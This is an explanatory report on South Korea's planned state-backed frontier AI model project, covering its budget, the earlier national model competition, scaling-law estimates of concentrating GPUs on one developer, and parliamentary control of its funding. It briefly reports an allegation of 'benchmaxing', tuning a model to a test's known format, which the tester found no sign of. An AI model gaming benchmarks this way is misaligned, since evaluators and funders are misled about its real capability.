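# Concentrating chips, data and talent on one developer in South Korea's frontier AI project

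## The October 2026 plan and the competition that came before it

South Korea's frontier AI project is a planned state-backed programme to build a Korean frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available anywhere at the time. Ryu Je-myung, second vice minister at the Ministry of Science and ICT, presented the plan to reporters in Seoul on Friday 2 October 2026. The government wants to invest about 4.7 trillion won (roughly $3.5 billion), have private investors match that sum, and begin development in March 2027. Korea already has a programme in which several teams compete to build home-grown models with state-supplied computing power, and the ministry drops the weakest at intervals. Ryu argued for a second programme on the grounds that Korea has to concentrate its resources to keep up at the frontier. The companies and experts the ministry consulted broadly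 agreed with him, as 안 reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]* (2026).

The policy is moving toward one developer, but the ministry has not named a recipient, and one developer need not mean one company. According to 凤凰网's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, single firms, consortia and special purpose entities may all bid. A special purpose entity would be a new company that the state and private firms set up and own together for this project alone. Ryu told reporters that the ministry had not yet settled who would be the anchor company, the firm that leads the project and is responsible for the model, or how other firms would join it. The outcome could therefore range from a single existing firm receiving everything to several firms seconding staff to a joint organisation, which would concentrate hardware and staff more than ownership.

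The state would put its money in as an equity investment, receiving shares in return, rather than as a grant. 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) had reported in September that the money would come through the Future Response Fund, a new state fund that draws on extra tax revenue from the chip boom.

The ministry has not set an official target for how good the model should be, and Ryu said it was still discussing one with experts. In *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*, a report for the technology outlet ZDNet Korea, 이 (2026) writes that Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies. He thought that with about 5 trillion won from the state and a similar amount from investors, Korea could come close to China's best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). In *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, 박 (2026)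 describes a more ambitious aim of overtaking the open models of the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Alibaba, but Ryu's quoted words support the more modest one.

Many of the questions at the briefing concerned the older programme, including whether it was over. Ryu said it was not, but his answers left enough doubt that the ministry issued a clarification the same night, which 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"* summarised. The existing competition will run to its planned end, and the frontier project is a new, separate programme that does not replace it. The ministry wants technology and people to move from that competition to the new project. It also wants existing models to be used more in industry, which is why Korean coverage calls the plan "two-track".

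### What the money would buy

The ministry had published a breakdown a month before the briefing, in the 2027 budget proposal that the cabinet approved on 1 September. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, lists three items, and 강 (2026), in *과기부 내년 예산 29.6조원 역대 최대…AI 예산 9.4조로 84% 급증*, gives the same figures. The largest is for GPUs, the processors that train and run large AI models. The ministry wants Vera Rubin-class GPUs, a new generation from Nvidia. The ministry measures the data in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.

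| Input | Amount (won) | What it would pay for | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3.85 trillion | 10,000 Vera Rubin-class GPUs | about 82% |
| Data | 800 billion | about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data | about 17% |
| Talent | 25 billion | a programme for "frontier talent" in generative AI | about 0.5% |

The three items total 4.675 trillion won. Both 4.7 trillion and 4.6 trillion are in circulation because some writers round the total and others cut it off after the first decimal. Leaving out the talent item gives 4.65 trillion, which leads to the same two figures. Ryu tends to say "about 5 trillion".

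The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December, and 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, puts the money for GPUs, data and talent at 4.6 trillion won. This is lower than the earlier figure, but the difference is most likely due to rounding rather than a cut, because 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*, notes that the ministry's whole AI budget stayed at the 9.4 trillion won that the government proposed in September. Neither article itemises the final amounts, however.

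The wider figure of 5.6 trillion won is the September proposal's total budget for top-tier AI "models and technology", rounded from 5.5937 trillion won. It includes the three items above and leaves a little over 900 billion won for other work, apparently including smaller and more efficient models, AI that runs on the user's own device, autonomous agents and security.

### How developers train a large model

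A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of multiplications and additions that uses them to turn a stretch of text into a prediction of the next token. The biggest current models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. At the start of training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The computer feeds in real text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a formula scores how far the prediction was from the token that actually followed. An algorithm then works backwards from this error to calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced it, and moves each one a small step in that direction. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help to predict text. Developers then turn it into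 a usable assistant through post-training, in which they show it examples of good answers and let it attempt tasks such as programming problems, strengthening whatever led to success.

The need for chips follows from the arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, each token costs about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

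A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in this calculation. GPUs can do many of these operations at once, but the chips in a training run also have to exchange their corrections constantly, so they need to be on one fast network. The way a government divides its hardware matters partly because five teams with a thousand chips each cannot simply combine their clusters when one of them wants to train a bigger model.

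Data is the second factor in the formula. A developer that runs short of good text can show the model the same text again, but the model learns less from each repetition, and poor text can harm it. The formula doesn't include the researchers, though their decisions determine how much a given amount of compute achieves. They choose the size and structure of the model, the mixture of texts and the size of the correction steps. Since a full training run is too expensive to repeat, they test these choices on small models first and then judge which results will still hold at a hundred times the scale. They also have to notice when a run that has been going for weeks is failing, and find out why. The inputs can partly replace one another, since a better method reaches the same quality with fewer operations, but a developer needs some of each to produce a model.

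### The foundation model competition

The older programme is officially called the independent AI foundation model project, or "Dokpamo" for short in Korean. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which others can build products. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the government launched the competition in June 2025 and set the teams a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. The comparison is with models from the latest six months, so the target rises as the leading models improve.

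According to 이, the ministry designed the competition as a process of compression. It gives each team GPUs and data, evaluates the results, eliminates some teams and continues with the rest. The ministry planned to choose two finalists through three evaluations and support them until the end of 2027. In practice, the support has been about 1,000 GPUs per team.

Five teams entered in August 2025, led by LG AI Research (the AI laboratory of the LG group), the mobile operator SK Telecom, Naver Cloud (part of Korea's largest search company), NC AI (an offshoot of the games company NCSoft) and the start-up Upstage. Kakao, the company behind Korea's dominant messaging app, and the telecoms company KT were not among the five. Both had failed at the presentation stage, before the competition proper, as 박 reported in *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열* (2026). Press accounts sometimes count other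 firms among the eliminated teams. Nam, for instance, lists Kakao alongside Naver and Motif Technologies.

The first evaluation, in January 2026, eliminated two teams. NC AI's overall score was too low. Naver Cloud was eliminated because the ministry held that its model, which used a pre-trained component from Alibaba's Qwen models, was not independent enough. This left three teams instead of the planned four, so the ministry opened an extra contest for the empty place. Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao declined to apply. Two start-ups, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, applied, and Motif won. The second evaluation, like the first, left three teams, and people disputed the fourth team's exit.

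That evaluation took place in August 2026. On 18 August, Ryu announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage would advance and that Motif had been eliminated (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*). The evaluation had three parts worth a total of 100 points.

| Part | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks (standard tests) | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
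| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

The benchmark part was worth 40 points, according to the ministry's question-and-answer session in 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. Twenty-five depended on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all over the world, and fifteen on tests by Korea's National Information Society Agency. No team reached 30 points. The average was 56 percent of the maximum, against 82 percent from the experts, but expert panels often mark generously, so the gap may not mean much.

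This was the first round in which the general public helped score the user part. About 1,400 people volunteered, and the ministry picked 200 of them at random. Of these, 185 took part, after some were excluded for conflicts of interest and a few did not submit answers. Their marks counted for 10 of the 25 points, and Ryu said they did not affect who advanced. The other 15 points seem to have come from specialist users.

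Motif failed even though it had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the best result of any Korean model, as the newspaper column 이 (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는* points out. Ryu acknowledged that its benchmark results stood out but said that it had done worse than the others on usability. 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다* concluded that usability had decided the contest, although Ryu denied at the same briefing that any single part had been decisive.

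The published gaps are consistent with both accounts. A team that came first on benchmarks could have led the others by at most 4 points in that part. If the same team came last with the experts and the users, it could have been up to 7.4 points behind the leaders in those parts. Nobody outside the ministry can check whether this happened to Motif, because the ministry didn't publish the teams' individual scores or name the winner of each part. Ryu would say only that three different teams had come first in the three parts. With margins this small, a different weighting might well have changed which teams survived.

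There had also been a dispute about "benchmaxing", the practice of tuning a model to the known format of a test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which replied that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the allegation did not affect the scoring. Motif objected to the result, but by 11 September the ministry had rejected the objection and promised to explain its reasons later.

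For the third round, the ministry promised each of the three survivors about 1,000 GPUs. Choi Dong-won, the ministry official in charge of AI infrastructure, valued these at about 40 billion won per team, assuming a six-month rental, or about 120 billion won for all three. The GPU item for the frontier project is about 32 times as large. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it compares six months' rent with the cost of acquiring the machines, but it gives an idea of the change in scale Ryu was asking for.

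유 (2026) wrote on 19 August, in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?*, that the competition's line-up and criteria had changed repeatedly and that the ministry was now reconsidering the format itself. The ministry had said on the day of the results that it was discussing a new system of support with other government departments. Those discussions led to the frontier project.

### From the budget proposal to the planned start

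Reports conflict on when the ministry will choose the two finalists. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, gives the end of 2026. The ministry's clarification of 2 October gives February 2027, as does Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, a later article in the same newspaper. February is much more plausible because the third round began in September and lasts until the end of January. The year-end date was probably the original plan, as Nam's article of 30 September describes it.

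"We will select two. That is certain," Ryu said, as translated by Jie (2026) in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*. The ministry says it will continue GPU support for the two selected teams through 2027 as planned. The teams have no automatic place in the frontier project, and in October it was still undecided whether they would have any advantage in applying for it.

The ministry wants to use the results of the third evaluation when it chooses whom to fund, but it plans to invite applications in December, two months before it will have those results. An industry expert who had served as an evaluator in the competition said this was bound to confuse the teams.

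- 1 September 2026: the cabinet approves the 2027 budget proposal, including the money for GPUs, data and talent.
- 8 September: the ministry's plan to invest 4.7 trillion won becomes public, in The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) and elsewhere.
- 30 September: after press reports that the government might abandon the competition, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promises that it will continue alongside frontier AI, as 서 reported in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"* (2026).
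- 2 October: Ryu presents the frontier project.
- 23 October: Bae tells the National Assembly that the ministry had first considered giving the work to the two finalists, and that it has not decided on a special purpose company. The account is in 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*.
- 2 December: the National Assembly passes the 2027 budget.
- December (planned): the ministry invites applications for the frontier project. The budget reports by 박 and 김 on 3 December mention neither a call for applications nor a chosen developer.
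- End of January 2027 (planned): the third round of the competition ends.
- Mid-February (planned): the ministry completes the third evaluation and names the two finalists.
- February, at the earliest: the ministry chooses the recipient of the equity investment.
- March 2027 (planned): development of the frontier model begins.

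## Why the ministry wants to concentrate resources

The ministry began to doubt its approach in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Korean officials took the model as a sign that the leading developers were pulling further ahead. From April to mid-June, they asked companies and experts whether the foundation model competition could go on as before. According to Ryu, whose account 이 recorded, those consulted agreed that Mythos had moved the contest between AI developers to a different level. The ministry decided that the competition was too small a programme to respond to that change.

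Officials had asked for a comparison of two ways to catch up: continuing to divide resources among rival teams while giving each more GPUs, or putting everything into one effort. Nam quotes Ryu as saying that the firms in the competition themselves thought the frontier "would require an approach like the frontier AI project".

It is hard to know how much weight to give this agreement, because Ryu did not name the companies or say how many disagreed, and a firm that expects to lead the project has a reason to favour it. But these firms are rivals and most of them will not lead it, so their agreement deserves some weight. They may, however, have been agreeing mainly to a much larger budget, which almost any AI company would welcome.

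Bae, the science minister, had already given the main figures at a press conference on 20 July, reported in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026). He said that Korean developers were each receiving the equivalent of roughly 500 to 735 GPUs, while a model of Mythos's class would need about 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, with hardware costing about 3.5 trillion won. At the time, he was still trying to persuade other ministries and the budget authorities. The third round of the competition has since raised the support to about 1,000 GPUs per team, but Ryu told 안 and other reporters in October that this was still too few to build a frontier model.

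In July, Bae linked 10,000 GPUs to a model like Mythos. By October the number of chips had not changed, but Ryu hoped only to come close to China's best open-weight models. If Bae's estimate was right, the hardware should be more than enough for Ryu's goal. Ryu's caution suggests that the ministry now expects less from the same hardware.

Ryu's argument also combines a claim about how much to spend with one about how to divide the resources. The claim that 1,000 GPUs are too few supports buying more, but not giving them all to one developer. If the ministry split 10,000 GPUs evenly between the two finalists, each would have 5,000 newer-generation GPUs, five times as many as a team has now. The case for a single developer therefore depends on how much a team loses by working with half, a third or a fifth of the chips.

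In his August column *[이성엽의 IT프리즘] 국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분* (2026), Lee Seong-yeob, a Korea University professor who writes on technology policy, granted that dividing resources encourages competition but doubted that teams with small shares could reach the scale needed against the largest American and Chinese models. He wanted the ministry to turn the existing competition into the frontier project, as one continuous programme, because two parallel programmes might duplicate each other. By October he was saying that Korean companies and public bodies would probably use a frontier model once it existed, and he wondered whether the older programme was still needed.

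### Bae's security argument

Bae's reasons concern access as much as performance. In July he said that governments increasingly treat the leading models as strategic assets and want to control them, and called the models "almost like nuclear weapons." In his view, the United States had moved from promoting open models toward closed ones, and China, whose companies still release open models, might eventually do the same. A country without a capable model of its own would then depend on permission from Washington or Beijing. At the National Assembly's audit on 6 October, he added that Korea needed the frontier project to respond to cybersecurity threats and to address unsolved problems facing humanity.

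The worry about access supports Ryu's goal. Korea could run a home-grown model on its own machines, and no foreign government could withdraw it. Chinese open-weight models already offer much of this, since a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer does next. For now, then, the main benefit of a Korean model of similar quality would be protection if China closed later models. Korean agencies may also be unwilling to use a Chinese model for sensitive work, which would make a Korean one more valuable.

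The goal fits less well with the worry about cyberattacks. An attacker with access to the best American model would still have a better tool than a defender whose model was only close to China's best. Bae also has a quicker and cheaper option. He said in July that the government could train existing Korean models further on security data and vulnerability scenarios so that they specialise in finding weaknesses, and that it planned to start using the result in the public sector before the end of 2026. The security case depends a good deal on how far such a model falls short of a frontier model in defending real networks, and Bae gave no estimate of this.

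### What a team loses with a fifth of the compute

Researchers have measured how much models improve with compute. The best-known measurement is from 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Their measure of quality was the loss, the average error in a model's predictions of the next token. They fitted a formula of this form:

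L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which comes from using too small a model and from training it on too little text. The researchers estimated the constants E, A, B, α and β from their results.

Suppose now that a developer has a fixed amount of compute C. Since C ≈ 6ND, a model that is one percent larger has to make do with about one percent less text. Enlarging the model shrinks the A term and increases the B term, and at the best compromise the two effects cancel, so that

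αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The two terms thus keep the same ratio to each other at every budget, which means that N^α and D^β grow in step. Together with C ≈ 6ND, this makes N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)). Putting that back into the A term gives

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which makes the combined exponent about 0.15. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published constants did not fit it well. Their own estimates, 0.348 and 0.366, give an exponent of about 0.18. With that exponent, a team with a fifth of the compute has 5^0.18, or about 1.33, times the reducible loss (the error that training can remove) of a team with all of it. The original constants give 1.28.

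The effect on total loss is much smaller. With the 2024 constants, a developer that spends 10^25 operations optimally would train a model of about 310 billion parameters on 5.3 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss would be 0.095, compared with 0.126 for a team with a fifth of the compute. Adding the irreducible loss of 1.817 gives totals of 1.912 and 1.943, so the larger model would on average give the correct next token a probability about 3 percent higher. That difference is modest but not negligible, because small differences in loss can accompany noticeable differences in what a model can do.

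Both papers are now mainly of historical interest. The largest models in the original experiments had about 16 billion parameters, so the example extends the curve far beyond the data. More importantly, the formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much effort into reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which the model practises on tasks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. He published the company's own loss figures there on 4 December.

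Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) lists Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet with nearly identical pretraining losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Test conditions differed between models, so the exact scores are uncertain, but those differences are unlikely to account for a 22-point gap. A small team that is good at reinforcement learning can overtake a larger one whose pretrained model predicts text better. However, reinforcement learning also takes many GPUs, so more chips still help, though at a different stage of training.

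Pretraining has changed as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Nobody has established how much of the acceleration came from more compute and how much from better methods. Progress in measured capabilities did not speed up by the same factor, and researchers disagree about why. A curve fitted to models from 2022 is therefore a weak guide to what Korean developers would gain from more chips in 2027.

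### Better algorithms instead of more chips

The main argument against concentration is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same quality with less compute. A smaller team could make up for having fewer chips with better methods, and several teams may find more of these methods than one team would.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they used this relation:

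capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The number b stands for the quality of the algorithms, and k for how much capability a developer gains from additional compute. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models by the American company Meta. Meta used the same methods and data within each family and varied only the size, so the differences in capability came from scale. The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about six, so each year developers needed roughly a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of capability.

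On this scale, a fivefold compute gap lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units. That is about half the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms at the estimated pace would make up for it in a little under eleven months. The table gives the corresponding figures for other ways of dividing the same chips, with the loss calculated from the 2024 constants.

| Teams sharing the chips equally | Share of each | Extra reducible loss compared with one team | Algorithmic progress that offsets the gap |
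|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one half | 13% | about 5 months |
| 3 | one third | 22% | about 7 months |
| 5 | one fifth | 33% | about 11 months |

The row for two teams is probably the most relevant, because the competition will end with two finalists. On these numbers, giving everything to one developer instead of splitting it evenly between two is worth about five months.

But the estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families alone give improvements of about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year, and Ho and colleagues give a full range from no improvement to fiftyfold. A fivefold gap would equal five months of progress at the fiftyfold rate and fourteen months at the fourfold rate. They also looked at the models with the best algorithms in each period, whether or not these were the most capable overall, and found an improvement of about ninefold a year. At that rate, the gap would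 equal a little under nine months of progress.

Korea wants to reach a level that others have already reached, and progress may be faster when catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models that matched an existing level with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Older work, using data that ended in 2023, had found a factor of about three. A critic replied in the comments that the new result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with far less. That makes the high figure a poor basis for planning, unless the Chinese models that Korea wants to match were also trained inefficiently.

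After eleven months of progress, the smaller team reaches the level that the larger team has today, but the larger team will have improved by then too. If both read the same papers and adopt the same methods, the gap stays the same. Dividing the chips helps only if it leads to better methods than one team would have found.

Suppose that five teams, each with a fifth of the chips, improve their algorithms at the same average pace as a single large team would, but that luck and judgement make some do better than others. The best of the five then needs methods five times as efficient as the large team's to match it. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation would have to be a factor of about four. With two teams and half the chips each, it would have to be about 3.4. Korean teams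 that hire from the same universities and follow the same foreign research seem unlikely to differ by that much within a year.

Even this is generous to the smaller teams, because finding better methods takes compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times experimental compute to the power of 0.45. A team that kept all its researchers but had only a fifth of the compute for experiments would progress about half as fast. If the ministry divided both the researchers and the chips equally among five teams, each would progress a fifth as fast, since the exponents add up to one. Together, the five would match the single large team only if they shared every improvement and never duplicated a discovery, which is unlikely among rivals in an elimination contest.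 The formula is a rough model, though, and leaves out the chance that a second team tries something the first would have dismissed.

Korea's own competition is an example of this. Motif, which had the best Artificial Analysis score of any Korean model in August 2026, entered late. If the ministry had chosen a single developer in August 2025, it would almost certainly not have chosen Motif. One case doesn't prove much, especially as the ministry's experts and users preferred other teams, but it suggests that officials could not have picked the best performer on that index in advance.

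Some methods also work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design uses only part of the model for each token. The design might save a tenth of the compute in a small training run, but make training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A small team would gain less from such a design and might reject it after a disappointing test. The effect should be modest between teams whose compute differs only by a factor of two or five.

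Both sides can use Kaplan's December statement. He wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. His colleague Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). A cluster of 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs could plausibly perform 10^26 operations within a few months. If that is enough for a frontier model, the number of chips in the final training run may not be Korea's biggest obstacle.

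The word "most" allows exceptions, however. A commenter under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Mythos, the model that alarmed the Korean ministry, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The total for a finished model excludes the many experiments that led to its methods, and Anthropic could run those on far more hardware than Korea plans to buy. His figures are a good reason to doubt that a larger final run would be enough to close the gap, but they do not show that five small laboratories would have found Anthropic's methods.

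The calculations support concentration, but less strongly than Ryu's comparison with 1,000 GPUs suggests. Most of the increase comes from the larger budget. Giving all of it to one developer instead of two adds perhaps five months, but makes the project rely on one group's judgement.

### What the model is supposed to achieve

Whether those five months matter depends on how far the Korean teams are from their goal. Motif scored 47 in August, but Ryu gave no score for the Chinese models he wants to approach, and 박 names only their makers. A fair comparison would also need scores from the same version of the index, because Artificial Analysis changes its tests from time to time. Lee Seong-yeob wrote in August that Korean models were improving fast but that the frontier was moving faster and a considerable gap remained. His judgement is plausible, but the Assembly would need a figure to check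 the result against.

Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs the Center for AI, Data and Policy at Gachon University, objects that the government has not defined its goal. He told Lee that the foundation model competition also began with the goal of building a frontier model, but "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He wants the government to state what the new project should achieve and how long that will take. He also suggested that it consider upgrading the existing models and avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

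The estimates by Ho and colleagues can be used to quantify Choi's point. Suppose the ministry wanted to match the best Chinese open-weight model of October 2026 and gave the developer until March 2028. If the compute needed to reach that level fell sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of about thirteen in those seventeen months. The goal would become much easier, but a model that reached it would be almost a year and a half out of date.

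A goal that moves with the frontier is far more demanding. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, of which better algorithms accounted for roughly 0.3. The remaining 0.25 had to come from more compute, and with k at 0.168 this means multiplying training compute by about 4.5 every year. A developer that bought 10,000 GPUs once and then kept up with everyone else's algorithms would still fall behind by about a quarter of a unit a year, nearly as much as it would lose by having a fifth of the chips. These figures are as uncertain as k, and they describe the leading models of all countries, while China's open-weight models may be improving at a different rate. But if the target moves, the ministry would have to plan for further purchases, which its case for concentration does not cover.

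The competition's 95 percent target moved with the frontier, but expressing it as a percentage was a weakness. A score of 57 on a test where the leader gets 60 meets the target, but those three points may represent a few weeks of progress on one benchmark and a year on another. Percentages are meaningless on the scale that Ho and colleagues use, because its zero point is arbitrary. A target in months would be clearer. For example, the ministry could promise that the Korean model will, at release, match the best Chinese open-weight model available six months earlier.

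Nine days before Lee published Choi's criticism, Ryu had said the ministry was still consulting experts on how to state a level the public would accept as worth the money, and that a model close to China's best could already solve many problems. Ryu's comparison with China's best models answers part of Choi's question, but he did not say which month's Chinese models he meant or when the Korean one would have to match them.

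## How the developer would be chosen, funded and owned

The National Assembly approved the money on 2 December 2026 without knowing who would receive it. Choi Dong-won of the science ministry had said in October that budget procedure kept him from announcing the details before the vote, 이 reported. Lawmakers therefore decided on an amount and a purpose, and the ministry will set the terms later.

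### From chip taxes to shares in a developer

The money comes from domestic tax revenue, which the government expects to exceed its long-term trend by 158.5 trillion won in 2027 because of the chip boom. This excess is the main income of the Future Response Fund, which the government designed to even out swings in tax revenue and pay for long-term investment. The September draft gave the fund 162.3 trillion won. The final figure is 201.5 trillion, mainly because the government will also pay in part of the 2026 surplus (임, 2026, *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*).

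A central account collects the income, and four other accounts spend it on young people, the regions, education and talent, and economic growth. The growth account can spend 13.7 trillion won in 2027. The government's fund bill allowed this account to make loans and buy shares as well as give grants. The changes lawmakers later agreed on did not affect that power, as far as the press reported them. The chips and data for the frontier project would cost 4.65 trillion won, about a third of the account.

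| Step | Amount (won) | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess tax revenue and other income enter the Future Response Fund | 201.5 trillion | In the 2027 budget |
| The fund's growth account pays for projects | 13.7 trillion | In the 2027 budget |
| The state buys shares through the frontier project | about 4.7 trillion | Money in the budget, terms open |
| The Korea Development Bank reviews the investment | – | Planned |
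| The developer receives the money | – | No developer yet |

The income will probably not last, because the National Assembly Budget Office expects tax revenue to exceed the trend in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030. The fund will start with 129.2 trillion won in reserve, more than twenty times the frontier investment, so it could afford a second purchase of chips. That purchase would have to compete with other uses of the reserve, though. The Assembly has already used the reserve to fund a net 4.1 trillion won of extra spending in 2027, including childcare and job support, and much of that spending will recur every year.

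The state is also borrowing while it saves. 김 (2026) reported in *적자국채 100조 찍고 104조 적립…미래기금 국회서 '빚투' 논란* that in September lawmakers attacked a government plan to issue more than 100 trillion won of new bonds and put a similar sum into the fund. The frontier investment therefore has a cost even if the money comes from a windfall. At an illustrative interest rate of 3 percent, retiring 4.7 trillion won of bonds instead would save about 140 billion won a year. The state's shares would have to earn more than that to be a good investment in purely financial terms. Bae and Ryu justify the project mainly by security and access, so they might accept a lower return, but the investment would then be partly a subsidy.

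### What the Assembly passed

The fund was the hardest part of the budget negotiations. Lawmakers from both main parties had asked for more parliamentary control over it in August. The opposition People Power Party feared the fund would become the government's "pocket money" or a permanent supplementary budget (박, 2026, *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요”*). The party also wanted the government to pay down debt first and objected that the regions would receive less tax revenue. The governing Democratic Party insisted on keeping the fund's basic structure.

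The ruling and opposition parties reached a deal on 2 December, the legal deadline for the budget, according to 조 (2026), *내년 예산 '극적 합의'…여야, '미래대응기금 벽' 어떻게 넘었나*. The government may now change planned spending by up to 20 percent without an Assembly vote, rather than the 30 percent it had wanted, and may use spare money in the fund to repay bonds. That night the Assembly passed the amended fund law by 158 votes to 95, with nine abstentions, according to 이데일리's *[속보]미래대응기금 설치법, 본회의 통과…찬성 158인* (2026). Experts still disagreed the next morning. Some said the state was still borrowing in order to save, while others called the deal a reasonable compromise, according to the headline of 박 (2026), *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*.

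The 20 percent limit applies to each major spending item, not to the fund as a whole. If the 4.65 trillion won for chips and data counts as one item, the government could raise or lower it by up to 930 billion won on its own authority. The original limit would have allowed a change of about 1.4 trillion won. If the item is a broader category that includes other AI programmes, the government has more room to shift money to or from the frontier project. 임 notes that because the items are so large, the government keeps considerable discretion even under the lower limit.

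The frontier project's money seems to have come through the Assembly unchanged, since the ministry's AI budget is still 9.4 trillion won. An opposition lawmaker was already using the project's figure of 4.6 trillion won on 6 October, two months before the vote, so the same figure in the final budget doesn't indicate a cut. The ministry's total budget grew by 81.5 billion won in the Assembly, to 29.7 trillion. Of that total, 8.3 trillion comes from the new fund, and the frontier project accounts for more than half of this 8.3 trillion. 박 and 김 mention no condition attached to the project's money in their 3 December reports on the ministry's budget.

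An ordinary condition might have required the ministry to show the Assembly the selection criteria or the shareholders' agreement before paying. Without one, the limit on changes restricts how much the government spends, but not which company receives the money or on what terms. The Assembly can still question ministers, audit the project and refuse money in later budgets, but by then the ministry may have bought most of the chips.

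### The call for applications

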